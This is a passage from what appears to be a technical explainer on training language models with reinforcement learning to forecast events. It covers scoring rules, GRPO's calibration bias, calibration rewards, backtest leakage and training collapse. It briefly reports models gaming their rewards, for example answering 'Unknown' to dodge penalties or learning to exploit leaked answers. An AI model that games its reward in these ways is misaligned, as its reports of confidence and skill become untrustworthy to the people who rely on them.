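*Narrow Decision Models* trains on a sum of the log score and the Brier score, because the log score corrects confident mistakes strongly, which is sometimes useful, and the Brier score keeps a few mislabelled examples from dominating training.

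Ye and colleagues also tested the log score, treating any probability below 0.001 as 0.001 to keep the reward finite. They point out that this makes the score no longer proper. If an event has a true chance of 0.0005, a forecaster who says 0 scores the same as one who says 0.0005 when the event happens, and slightly better when it doesn't. The incentive to say 0 is tiny and affects only very rare events.

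*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger distortion. The researchers started with a small language model that accurately predicted which of 12 possible outcomes would result when a simulated robot pushed a cube. They then trained it further on truthful comparisons, in which a judge that knew the real outcome picked the closer of two candidate outcomes. The Bradley-Terry objective, a standard formula for learning from preferences, raised the winner's probability relative to the loser's. After this training, the model placed 33 to 43 percentage points of probability on outcomes that never occurred in the given situation.

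This can happen if, for example, the cube always ends up on the left or the right, with equal probability, and never in the middle. Whenever it lands on the left, "middle" beats "right" because it is closer, so "middle" gains probability without ever occurring. Training on the outcomes themselves put at most 1.4 points on outcomes that never occurred, as did a formula that used the same comparisons but took the judge's rule into account. The experiment covers one simulated task and one small model, but before training, Shi and colleagues correctly computed where the Bradley-Terry objective would lead.

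### Learning from the chosen option alone

Some models give each option a probability directly instead of writing a number as text. If the right option is known, training can differentiate the Brier score without sampling. But the message router from the first section gets feedback only on whether the unit it chose was right. *Narrow Decision Models* describes a reward that still gives the Brier gradient in this case, and credits the observation to Anthony Maio's open-source project eve-rlcd.

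The model samples option a with its stated probability pₐ. The outcome oₐ is 1 if that option was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the reward is oₐ − pₐ. The expected update is

Σ pₐ(oₐ − pₐ)∇log pₐ = Σ (oₐ − pₐ)∇pₐ = −½ ∇ Σ (pₐ − oₐ)²

The sums run over all options. The first step uses pₐ∇log pₐ = ∇pₐ, and the second applies the chain rule in reverse. The result is half the gradient that lowers the Brier score summed over the options. With two options, that sum is double today's Brier score, so the update follows the gradient of today's score exactly. The update has to treat the reward as a constant, even though the reward contains pₐ.

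The reward oₐ − pₐ is the same error as the rain forecaster's. An option that is right 70% of the time and has a stated probability of 0.7 gets an average reward of zero, so its updates cancel out on average. If the stated probability is 0.9, a right answer receives 0.1 and a wrong one receives −0.9. The average is then −0.2, and the option becomes less likely.

Sampling adds noise, though, because each update is based on only one option. *Narrow Decision Models* therefore uses direct scoring for its own training data, where the right answers are known, and recommends reinforcement learning only for cases like the router's.

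### How dividing by the standard deviation breaks calibration

GRPO in its original form doesn't stop at subtracting the group's average. It also divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantageᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / (std(R) + ε)

Rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by the standard deviation puts the rewards for different prompts on a common scale. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) argues that the treatment of this standard deviation, not the choice of baseline, distinguishes GRPO from its best-known variants.

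Dividing by the standard deviation is fairly harmless for a mathematics problem. In the earlier example with one correct rollout out of four, the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantages grow from 0.75 and −0.25 to 1.73 and −0.58. Because they all grow by the same factor and the correct answer is the same every time the problem comes up, the division changes how much weight the problem gets but not the direction of the update.

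A forecasting question is different, because the standard deviation of the rewards depends on how the event turned out. Suppose the true probability is q and the rollouts' forecasts cluster around an average of p, with a small standard deviation s. One rollout states p + d. Its reward is −(1 − p − d)² if the event happens and −(p + d)² if it doesn't. Leaving out terms in d², which are tiny, gives these advantages:

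| | Event happens (probability q) | Event doesn't happen (probability 1 − q) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward minus group mean | 2(1 − p)d | −2pd | 2(q − p)d |
| Standard deviation of rewards | 2(1 − p)s | 2ps | |
| Advantage after division | d/s | −d/s | (2q − 1)d/s |

If q = 0.7, the average push without the division is upwards when p is below 0.7, downwards when p is above 0.7, and zero at 0.7. With the division, the average push is 0.4d/s whatever the forecasts are. If the forecasts have reached 0.9, the undivided push is −0.4d, which would lower them, but the divided push still raises them, so they keep climbing towards 1. If q is below one half, the divided push makes them fall towards 0.

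The Brier score discourages exaggerated forecasts because a confident miss loses more than a hit gains. For an event that happens 70% of the time, raising a forecast of p = 0.9 by a small amount d gains about 0.2d when the event happens and loses about 1.8d when it doesn't, so the average score gets worse. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gains and losses the same size, so the more frequent outcome determines which way the forecast moves. The log score has the same problem because the division also cancels its slopes of 1/p and 1/(1 − p).

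Subtracting the mean does not cause this problem. The mean includes each rollout's own reward, so with 16 rollouts the average update is 15/16 of its proper size, but its direction is correct.

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) traced this overconfidence to the division and tested it in two experiments. In the first, they simulated 10,000 yes/no questions in 20 categories, each with its own random probability of "yes". A minimal model chose a forecast between 0.01 and 0.99 for each category, with the log score as its reward. With standard GRPO, the model learned to forecast 0.99 for every category with a true probability above one half and 0.01 for every category below. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, was 0.239. Without the division, the error was 0.002.

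In the second experiment, a 4-billion-parameter language model predicted whether, in real biology experiments, turning down a particular gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in a cell. With GRPO, the calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. PPO and RLOO, which don't divide, were about as well calibrated as GRPO without the division. Accuracy, with forecasts above 0.5 counted as "yes", was almost the same in all four cases, so a team that tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

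Bereket and Leskovec also calculated the bias for a true probability of 0.7. The division caused little bias when the model's forecasts were spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.99. The bias was larger once the forecasts clustered around 0.7, and it kept growing as they moved towards 1. A model can therefore start learning normally and become overconfident later.

Ye and colleagues proved more generally that, with large groups and any number of possible answers, the divided update moves forecasts toward the wrong target. The target for each outcome is its true probability divided by the standard deviation of the rewards when that outcome occurs, rescaled so that the targets sum to one. In the example with q = 0.7, the target is 0.845 if the forecasts cluster at the correct value. Once they reach 0.845, the target has risen to about 0.93.

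With three or more possible answers, the target can also be too flat or shift probability from one answer to another. The proof assumes that all the rollouts have the same evidence, but in practice each one runs its own searches. In Ye and colleagues' training runs, the division made forecasts too extreme. With the log score as the reward, it worsened the final Brier score from 0.687 to 0.779, on a scale from 0 to 2, but did not significantly change how often the model's top answer was right.

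### Rewarding correct answers and honest confidence

Most RLVR training uses neither score, only a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an event has a probability of 0.7 and the model answers "yes" with probability x, its expected reward is 0.7x + 0.3(1 − x), which is highest when the model always answers "yes" (x = 1). The slope is 2q − 1 = 0.4, where q = 0.7. This is the same as in the divided push above, so the division in effect turns a reward for honest probabilities into a reward for guessing right.

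A model can also give an answer and state separately how confident it is. A reward for correctness alone ignores the stated confidence, so it doesn't train the model to match that confidence to its chance of being right. A correct answer earns the same reward whether the model marks it "99% sure" or "50% sure", even if it was a lucky guess.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a simple change, which they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The reward is correctness minus a Brier penalty:

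R = o − (p − o)²

Here o is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and p is the stated confidence.

With the Brier penalty alone, the model could avoid any penalty by giving answers that are certainly wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct and an honest confidence of 0.6 would do worse, averaging −0.24.

Adding the reward for correctness removes the temptation. If an answer has a probability q of being correct, the expected reward is

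q − [(p − q)² + q(1 − q)] = q² − (p − q)²

For any answer, the best confidence to state is p = q, which earns q² on average. Since q² rises with q, the best answer to give is the one most likely to be correct. The 60% answer now averages 0.36, an answer with a 30% chance of being correct averages 0.09, and the deliberately wrong answer still earns 0.

The argument does not work with the log score. On average, an honest 60% answer would earn 0.6 for correctness and lose 0.67 on the log score, for a total of −0.07, so the deliberately wrong answer would score higher. Giving correctness more weight shrinks the problem but never removes it, because the log score changes too steeply near 0. Damani and colleagues showed that the argument holds for any proper score with a bounded gap between the penalties for a right and a wrong answer, if correctness has enough weight.

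Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on a model with 7 billion parameters. They trained one version on 20,000 questions based on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed for each answer, so some answers could be found in the text and others had to be guessed. They trained another version on 15,000 mathematics problems. They left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

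| | Accuracy, correctness reward | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, correctness reward | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Six other datasets, after training on HotpotQA | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The 0.37 in the first row is exactly the error of a model that is right 63% of the time and always reports 100% confidence. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, this model's confidence would be higher for the right answer only half the time. With RLCR, it was higher for the right answer 69% of the time.

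The comparison is slightly unfair, because the model trained on correctness had not practised stating its confidence, and the researchers asked for it only at the end. But the reward accounts for most of the improvement. Instructing that model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

On unfamiliar datasets, RLCR reduced calibration error from the untrained model's 0.40 to 0.21, which is still large, while rewarding correctness alone increased it. A separate model trained to judge the answers reached 0.24 but required running two large models. RLCR did not always preserve accuracy. After training on mathematics, the RLCR model scored 50.9% on other subjects, compared with 52.5% for the model trained on correctness alone.

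The theorem describes the best possible policy, but training may have trouble reaching it. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) shows that when a model is overconfident, the update that most improves accuracy and the update that most improves calibration point partly in opposite directions. The result assumes that the model tends to be more confident when it is right. Making correct answers more likely then also makes confident answers more likely, while calibration requires lower confidence. Both goals can still be met by the end of training, but individual updates must trade one off against the other.

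Some attempts fail altogether. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a run that trained a 14-billion-parameter model with an RLCR-style reward. Over 437 training steps, the model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while its accuracy moved between 69% and 81%. The run was only lightly tuned, so it is weak evidence against the method.

A likely reason for such failures is that on-policy training learns only from the confidence values that rollouts state, a limitation that *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. If every rollout states 0.92, the correct ones get a reward of 0.99 and the wrong ones get −0.85. The rewards then differ only because of correctness, and no rollout shows that 0.75 would have scored better. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that even after RLCR training,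 stated confidences cluster on a few values that right and wrong answers share. It instead reads the confidence from the model as a number that training can differentiate directly, without sampling it as text.

### One outcome for a whole chain of reasoning

The right score and an undivided advantage do not determine how much credit each step deserves. AlphaBet applies a single advantage to everything the model writes for a forecast, including its search queries, its reasoning and the final number.

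Suppose the true probability of a rate cut is 0.3. One rollout weighs the evidence properly and predicts 0.3, while another mistakes an old article for a new one and predicts 0.8. If the bank cuts rates, their rewards are −0.49 and −0.04, so their advantages are −0.225 and +0.225, and the update makes the misreading more likely. If the bank doesn't cut, the advantages are +0.275 and −0.275. Because the second outcome occurs 70% of the time, the careful rollout's advantage averages +0.125, but 30% of the updates still reward the mistake.

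The remedy, as with the die in the first section, is to average over many questions. The careful rollout's advantage has a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of about 0.23. If the same mistake recurred on every question, it would take about 13 independent questions for the average advantage to be two standard errors above zero. If the mistake moved the forecast only from 0.3 to 0.4, it would take about 340. Halving the size of the mistake quadruples the number of questions needed, so training can remove large errors of reasoning long before it can detect small ones.

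More rollouts on the same question don't reduce this noise, because they all share the same outcome. Forecasting the same event on several dates doesn't help much either. Ye and colleagues had 3,965 question-date pairs for training, but these covered only 1,028 events. The extra dates gave the model practice with different amounts of evidence, but a surprising outcome was still surprising on every date.

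The score also doesn't distinguish poor research from poor judgement. Ye and colleagues proved that the average loss compared with an ideal forecaster is the sum of an information gap and a reporting gap. The information gap is the loss from not finding relevant evidence, and the reporting gap is the loss from stating a probability that doesn't match the evidence found. Training lowers the sum, but one gap can still grow while the other shrinks.

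Delayed effects are even harder to learn from. In one version of AlphaBet, the model keeps a notebook from one forecast date to the next. A note written in March may improve the April forecast, but the March update uses only the March forecast's score, so the note gets no credit for that improvement. The version with the notebook forecast slightly worse than the one without, and Ye and colleagues suggest that the missing credit may be why.

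PPO partly addresses this problem by training a second predictor to estimate the expected reward at each point in the text, so different parts of a rollout can get different advantages. If the estimate drops just after the model misreads an article, that step gets a lower advantage. This helps only if the estimates are accurate, and in Bereket and Leskovec's biology experiment, PPO was no better calibrated than methods that give every word the same advantage.

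Good calibration is therefore weak evidence of good reasoning. Bereket and Leskovec caution that the text preceding their models' well-calibrated predictions doesn't necessarily contain rigorous reasoning about uncertainty. A model can learn that questions of a certain type come out "yes" about 30% of the time, state 0.3, and give an argument that had nothing to do with the number. Its outcome-based reward would be just as high as if the argument had produced the prediction.

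## Does training on real events make a model a better forecaster?

Training on real events usually makes a model a better forecaster, but the gains are modest and clearest in calibration. Several teams have trained language models on the outcomes of thousands of real events and tested them on other events. The models forecast better after training, and some matched much larger models. None reliably beat the market price in the experiments that compared them with prediction markets.

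Nearly all of these experiments are backtests. A language model's original training data has no information about events after a certain date, so researchers can ask the model to forecast events that have already happened since then and score the answers immediately, rather than waiting months. However, any hint of the outcome that reaches the model makes it look like a better forecaster than it is.

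### One pass through Polymarket

On Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions. For each question, they picked a random date while it was open, gave the model news headlines from before that date, and used the negative of the Brier score as the reward. In a second round, they added about 100,000 questions generated by software from Lightning Rod Labs, the company where three of the authors work. The model saw each question once, in chronological order. They tested it on 1,265 questions with forecast dates after the last training outcome.

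| | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

ReMax subtracts a baseline from the reward and does not divide the result by anything. It closed about 40% of the gap between the untrained model and the market. Its score of 0.190 comes from combining seven forecasts, which makes its lead over o1's 0.202 less impressive. Trained on only the 10,000 real questions, ReMax scored 0.199, hardly different from o1.

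Turtel and colleagues also simulated buying one share per question on whichever side the model's forecast favoured. ReMax made $52 on an outlay of $433, and o1 made $39. A forecaster can make money against a market that has a better Brier score. Suppose the true probability is 0.6, the price is 50 cents and the forecast is 0.9. The forecast is less accurate than the price, but it correctly implies that the share is underpriced, so buying earns 10 cents a share on average before fees. Nearly all of ReMax's profit came from questions priced between 40 and 60 cents. Every model made a profit, including the untrained one, even when it had to bet on every question. That is surprising for such an accurate market, and out-of-date prices or leaked news could explain it as well as skill could.

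Some of the training runs went wrong. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. In one case, the model described it as extremely unlikely that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event with Emmanuel Macron, then gave a probability of 0.000. GRPO's division by the standard deviation causes overconfidence, for the reason given in the previous section. Removing that division cut the share of extreme forecasts to 7.9%, but the resulting model sometimes switched between English and Chinese in mid-sentence or produced broken phrases.

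For the larger run, the researchers added penalties for gibberish, out-of-place foreign text and missing explanations. Both problems became milder but did not disappear, and 13.1% of forecasts were in the extreme ranges. The researchers also made only one pass through the data, because on repeated passes the model learned what had happened instead of how to forecast it.

### Skill or base rates?

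If most of the events in a set of yes/no questions don't happen, a model can improve its score just by lowering all its forecasts. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* warns that rewards based only on outcomes may encourage this in some set-ups.

The results in *Future-as-Label* are open to this doubt. A team entirely from Lightning Rod Labs trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 generated questions, with the log score as the reward. They tested it on 500 similar questions and on 293 from Metaculus, a platform where people submit probabilities instead of trading.

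| | Brier, before | Brier, after | Calibration error, before | Calibration error, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Generated questions | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

An untrained model seven times larger scored 0.211 and 0.226. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained 32-billion-parameter model made little difference, so steadier forecasts alone don't explain the improvement. But before training, that model was barely better than always forecasting 50%, which scores 0.25, and the paper doesn't include a comparison with always forecasting the base rate.

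Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* compares a model's forecasts before and after training on real events. Mantic, which builds AI forecasting systems, wrote it as a guest post in March 2026. The company trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this happen before that date?" and tested it on a Metaculus tournament from the second quarter of 2025. The tournament uses a log score, rescaled so that always predicting 50% gets 0 and certainty in the right answer gets 100. Always predicting 18.8%, the share of "yes" outcomes in the previous tournament, scored 22.3. The model scored 38.6 before Mantic's training and 45.8 after it, slightly more than Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

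A score of 38.6 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 65% assigned to the actual outcomes, and 45.8 corresponds to 69%. For the constant forecast, it was 58%. The model was therefore using evidence about individual questions, although some of the gain from training may have come from better calibration.

The constant forecast's score also implies that about 23% of Mantic's test questions resolved "yes". If the same was true of the Metaculus questions in *Future-as-Label*, forecasting 23% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.177, about the same as the trained model's 0.179. The two question sets are different, so this is only a reason for caution.

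The two projects also differ on the reward. Mantic found training steadier with the Brier score than with the log score, and suspects the log score's noisier gradients are the reason. *Future-as-Label* trained successfully with the log score after limiting forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999. Mantic also found that batch sizes above 64 tended to destabilise training. This is puzzling because averaging over more outcomes should reduce noise, and Mantic's post doesn't explain the result.

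### Questions without a list of answers

A habit of saying "no" doesn't help a model answer a question like "Who will be confirmed as the new prime minister of Ukraine?" *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenForesight, a training set of such questions. One language model wrote questions from about 248,000 news articles, and a second filtered and edited them, leaving about 52,000 questions. For each question, the 8-billion-parameter model being trained gave one answer and the probability that it was right. Another language model checked the answer against the true one.

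They compared three rewards:

- **Accuracy alone.** The model became so overconfident that its score for accuracy and confidence combined was worse than if it had always stated a confidence of zero.
- **Correctness minus a Brier penalty.** This is the RLCR reward from the previous section. Calibration improved, but the model answered "Unknown", with a confidence near zero, to about 40% of questions.
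- **The sum of the two.** "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. Accuracy was the highest of the three, and the combined score was as good as with the second reward.

RLCR's reward explains the "Unknown" answers. A guess with a 5% chance of being right, stated with 5% confidence, earns an average of only 0.05², or 0.0025, barely more than "Unknown" does. An extra point for a correct answer raises this average to 0.0525, or 21 times as much. Stating an honest confidence still maximizes the expected reward, because the extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence. As with the message router, a model that never guesses gets no evidence about which guesses are good.

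The final model, OpenForecaster-8B, had a better combined score than gpt-oss-120b on 302 test questions about later events. Its calibration also improved on general-knowledge and science tests unrelated to forecasting. The researchers trained it on the same questions five times and saw no notable difference between random order and time order. Turtel and colleagues saw overfitting on repeated passes, and it is unclear why OpenForecaster-8B did not overfit.

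Some of what the models learned was specific to the type of question. In a smaller comparison, training on yes/no questions barely improved open-ended forecasts, and training on open-ended questions did not improve yes/no forecasts. Results on logical consistency were also mixed. The paper's main text reports a 44% improvement on one measure, but a table in its appendix gives 15%. According to that table, the trained model also became 46% worse on a check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, which should not happen if a forecaster has a coherent picture of the future.

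### Learning to look for evidence

Mantic trained its model only to turn research into a forecast, and separate agents did the research on each question beforehand. The model also had a tool for describing when an event might happen as a mixture of scenarios. Without the research and the tool, training added 3 points instead of 7, and the model never reached 38.6 points, the score of the model with both before training.

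AlphaBet, whose training the previous section described, also learns to search. Training by Ye and colleagues reduced its Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on one set of events from spring 2026 and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. Brier scores here run from 0 (best) to 2 (worst), and giving every answer the same probability would have scored 0.771 on the first set and 0.680 on the second. The researchers then swapped the evidence gathered by the trained and untrained models, and found that the trained model both gathered better evidence and used it better. Training on several forecast dates per event worked better than training on one.

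A similar experiment had a weaker result. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model on 2,113 Polymarket questions, letting it choose its own searches but hiding the market price. After training, its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and its searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question. It gave a forecast almost every time, up from 79% of the time. Afifi and colleagues emphasise that it beat four leading commercial models, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256 for the best of them, Claude Opus 4.5. A difference of 0.002 on 265 questions is far too small to rank the two. More importantly, always saying 50% would have scored better, at 0.25. The questions were hard because the researchers had left out any that the market priced below 10% or above 90%, but the market price still scored 0.189.

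In one published rollout, the trained model scored well despite poor research. The question, dated 11 June 2026, was whether Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The model searched for Trump's positions in the 2024 election campaign, and a filter against leaks blocked two pages it tried to read. It could look up the market price in this version of the experiment, but never did. It forecast a probability of 0.20 and the question resolved "no", which gave an excellent Brier score of 0.04.

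### Waiting for the outcome

The alternative to a backtest is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, built a system that does this every day:

1. It collects about 2,000 possible questions from 72 websites and keeps 500 that should resolve the next day. A typical one asks whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F.
2. At 20:00, the model starts on the new questions. It has to search the web at least once per rollout, and it makes four forecasts for each question. The system stores the complete rollouts.
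3. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the outcomes and adds a reward to each stored rollout.
4. It replays the rollouts and updates the model with GRPO.

Han and colleagues ran this loop for eight days with three small models, of 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They tested all the daily versions on the same 500 questions, and accuracy, Brier score and calibration generally improved from day to day. The trained models also did better on multiple-choice and numerical questions, which they weren't trained on. This is some evidence against the base-rate explanation, since a habit of saying "no" doesn't help with those questions. However, the benchmark was small, with at most 50 questions a day for five days.

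Outcomes were often late, even for next-day questions. Over five days, the system discarded 35.65% of questions because it found no outcome at the scheduled time. At that rate, about 320 questions a day remained, or roughly 2,600 for the whole run. Questions about postponed events, or whose sources report slowly, are more likely to be discarded, which can bias what the model learns.

Delay also makes the data off-policy. On this timetable, the model starts each new batch half an hour before the update from the previous batch, so the rollouts are about one update old when the system learns from them. The questions people most want answered often take much longer to resolve. If they took three months, the rollouts would be about 90 updates old, and the reward would apply to reasoning that the current model might no longer produce.

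Training can avoid the wait for outcomes by using the current market price as the target, which is available at once and much less noisy. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, a 2025 Oxford thesis, used an artificial test to estimate how much removing the noise helps. The test used school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a probability. A small model trained on the true answers got about 75% of the problems right after 512 examples. When each target was instead a random "yes" or "no" drawn with that probability, the model averaged about 65%, slightly below a model rewarded only for the format of its answers.

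The comparison probably understates the value of outcomes as a training signal, because the run was short and the thesis kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which its author acknowledged as a weakness in a note added in October 2026. Market prices are also sometimes wrong, and a model trained to match them gets no reward for correcting their errors.

### How the answer gets into a backtest

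In 2024, several reports claimed that language models forecast nearly as well as superforecasters, the small group of people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang et al., 2025) describes how these claims were discredited. Some studies had too few questions to support their conclusions. Others asked about events the model already knew from its training data, or let it find articles online that were written after the outcome.

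Later experiments avoid the obvious mistakes, but the choice of questions can still give away the answer. Suppose that in January a website lists 100 questions of the form "Will this official resign by December?", and that 20 of the officials will eventually resign. By June, 10 have resigned. A researcher who collects only resolved questions in June gets those 10, all with the answer "yes", because a "no" can't be final until December. Turtel and colleagues therefore limited their test to questions originally due to close before they built the data set. They also had another model, OpenAI's o3, check the headlines for news from after the forecast date, and excluded the affected questions.

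The wording of generated questions can also leak the answer. Chandak and colleagues found the answer in over 40% of the questions they had selected. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made their model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Training helped once they removed the leaks, and 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than 30,000 with only the leaks removed. *Curating the Future*, the version of this work presented at a 2026 conference, focuses on selecting questions carefully.

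Search is the hardest source of leaks to control. Websites update old articles without changing the date, and a search engine's ranking can reflect what became important later. Chandak and colleagues used frozen monthly news archives and excluded everything from the last month before the outcome. Afifi and colleagues let the model search the live web but blocked prediction-market sites, removed results with late dates and had another model check what was left. Frozen archives are safer but contain less evidence. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* points out that nobody yet knows how closely results on frozen archives match live performance.

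Mantic's test has a different weakness. The training questions run to December 2025, but the test questions come from the second quarter of that year. Research collected for a November question could mention the outcome of an event in May, so the model may have learned facts about the test period during training.

Even small leaks matter. If 5% of test questions leak, and the model's Brier score on those falls from 0.20 to 0, its average score improves by 0.01, which is about the size of the lead over o1 in Turtel and colleagues' experiment. A leak in a shared prompt helps every model, but a model trained on leaky prompts may have learned to exploit leaks.

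Han and colleagues asked about future events, which rules out leaked outcomes, but their models could still find other people's forecasts by searching prediction-market sites. Some of the improvement over the eight days could therefore come from learning to look up the market price. When Afifi and colleagues hid the market price, the Brier score worsened by 0.055 to 0.075 for the commercial models and by about 0.04 for their own, several times more than any effect of training they found. A comparison between two forecasters therefore means little unless both can see the price or neither can.

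Few of these experiments show how much results vary by chance from one training run to the next. The confidence intervals from Turtel and colleagues, *Future-as-Label* and Han and colleagues account for the choice of test questions but not for this variation. The Oxford thesis reports two training runs on market prices for each of three model sizes, and the best and worst of the six runs both used the largest size.

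Some of the authors also have a commercial interest in the results. Lightning Rod Labs has proprietary software for generating forecasting questions, Mantic enters its system in tournaments, and Thinking Machines provides the training service that Mantic used. Commercial interest can't explain all of the improvements, because university-based groups such as Chandak and colleagues have found them too. *Future-as-Label* released its data and trained model, so others can check its figures.

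### What a flat curve means

Mantic kept training after its model reached 45.8 points, but the test score stopped improving. This doesn't show that the model had converged in the terms of the first section, because its parameters and individual forecasts could still have been changing. Nor does it show that accuracy had reached the best attainable level. The limit might have been the research, the 10,000 questions, the size of the model or the noise in the outcomes. The version without research levelled off much lower, which suggests that information was at least part of the limit.

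The thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* reached a similar conclusion. Its models had 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and received short news summaries. After training on market prices, all three sizes levelled off at about the same score, and the author inferred that the summaries were limiting their performance. Longer summaries helped, but they helped a commercial model without this training more than the small trained ones. The evidence is at most suggestive, because there were only two runs per size and the results for the largest models varied so much.

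The same thesis contains a flat curve that reflects a clear failure. Its models, which trained on real outcomes and looked up evidence in old versions of Wikipedia, settled on answering 50% to every question, for a Brier score of 0.25. The author attributes this to noise in the outcomes. GRPO makes it hard for the models to recover, because identical forecasts earn identical rewards and so produce no update.

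Most of the other runs ended too early to show where their scores would have levelled off. *Future-as-Label* made 160 updates with 32 questions each, one pass through its 5,120 questions, and its scores were still improving at the end. Han and colleagues stopped after eight days. Even a perfect forecaster would score above zero, because some events are unpredictable, but the models in these experiments had not reached that limit. On Turtel and colleagues' questions, the best model scored 0.190 and the market 0.151, so at least 0.039 of the model's error was avoidable.

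### Against people and markets

The gap between models and the best human forecasters has narrowed quickly. Lee and colleagues cite results from summer 2024 on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions whose answers aren't yet known. Superforecasters did best, with a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the general public's median forecast and 0.122 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models of the time. By autumn 2025, according to the Thinking Machines post, Mantic's system beat the community's combined forecast and most of the professional forecasters in the Metaculus Cup, a leading tournament. That system used off-the-shelf models with extensive research, and Mantic had not trained any of them on outcomes.

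Market prices are a tougher standard. In Afifi and colleagues' experiment, published in October 2026, models that could see the market price scored between 0.186 and 0.215. The price alone scored 0.189, and no model reliably beat it. All the commercial models tested had successors by late 2026, so the result may understate what the newest ones can do.

Outcome training may be most valuable for producing a forecaster that makes different mistakes from other models. Mantic searched for the best combination of five forecasts from its trained model and several leading models. The best one used two forecasts from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and it beat each model alone. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 made such similar forecasts that combining just those two added little. Mantic's post doesn't mention using separate questions to choose the combination, so the size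 of the advantage may not carry over to new events.

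## Why does training sometimes collapse when the reward is correct?

A model trained on accurate rewards can improve for hundreds of updates and then lose most of what it learned. In one experiment, a 30-billion-parameter model's score on competition mathematics fell from 0.293 to 0.067, even though the same rule checked its answers throughout. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) counts a run as collapsed if its reward falls by more than half within 50 updates and stays that low for at least 10.

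Most explanations start from a slight mismatch between the policy that generates the rollouts and the policy that the update changes, which makes nominally on-policy training slightly off-policy. Off-policy data is also part of the deadly triad, but GRPO doesn't bootstrap, so these collapses need a different explanation.

### Two programs running one model

Large-scale training uses two programs. The sampler, which engineers build for speed, generates the rollouts. The trainer then calculates the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) and computes the gradients. After an update, the sampler copies the trainer's new weights. Even with the same weights, the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens.

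One reason is that computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions matters. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit number format that rounds 2.5 to 2, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 = 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) = 2. The sampler writes one token at a time while the trainer processes a whole text in parallel, so they often add the same numbers in different orders. Many samplers also quantise the model, storing its numbers less precisely to save time and memory.

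The differences are usually tiny, but a few are large. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the two programs on one sentence from an 8-billion-parameter model. After "The problem states", the sampler's most likely next word was "that", while the trainer's was a colon and a line break. In training runs with a smaller model, the two programs' probabilities for the most extreme tokens differed by a factor of about 2.7.

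Data also goes stale, because engineers often split a large batch of rollouts into parts and update the model after each part, so the later parts come from an older policy than the one being updated. Long tasks make this worse. A coding agent may work for hours or days on one rollout, and the weights can change many times before it finishes.

### Why the exact correction is unstable

The standard correction multiplies each token's update by the importance ratio, which is the trainer's probability for the token divided by the sampler's. If the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the sampler gives it 0.2, the token appears too rarely in the rollouts, and the ratio of 1.5 compensates by scaling up its update.

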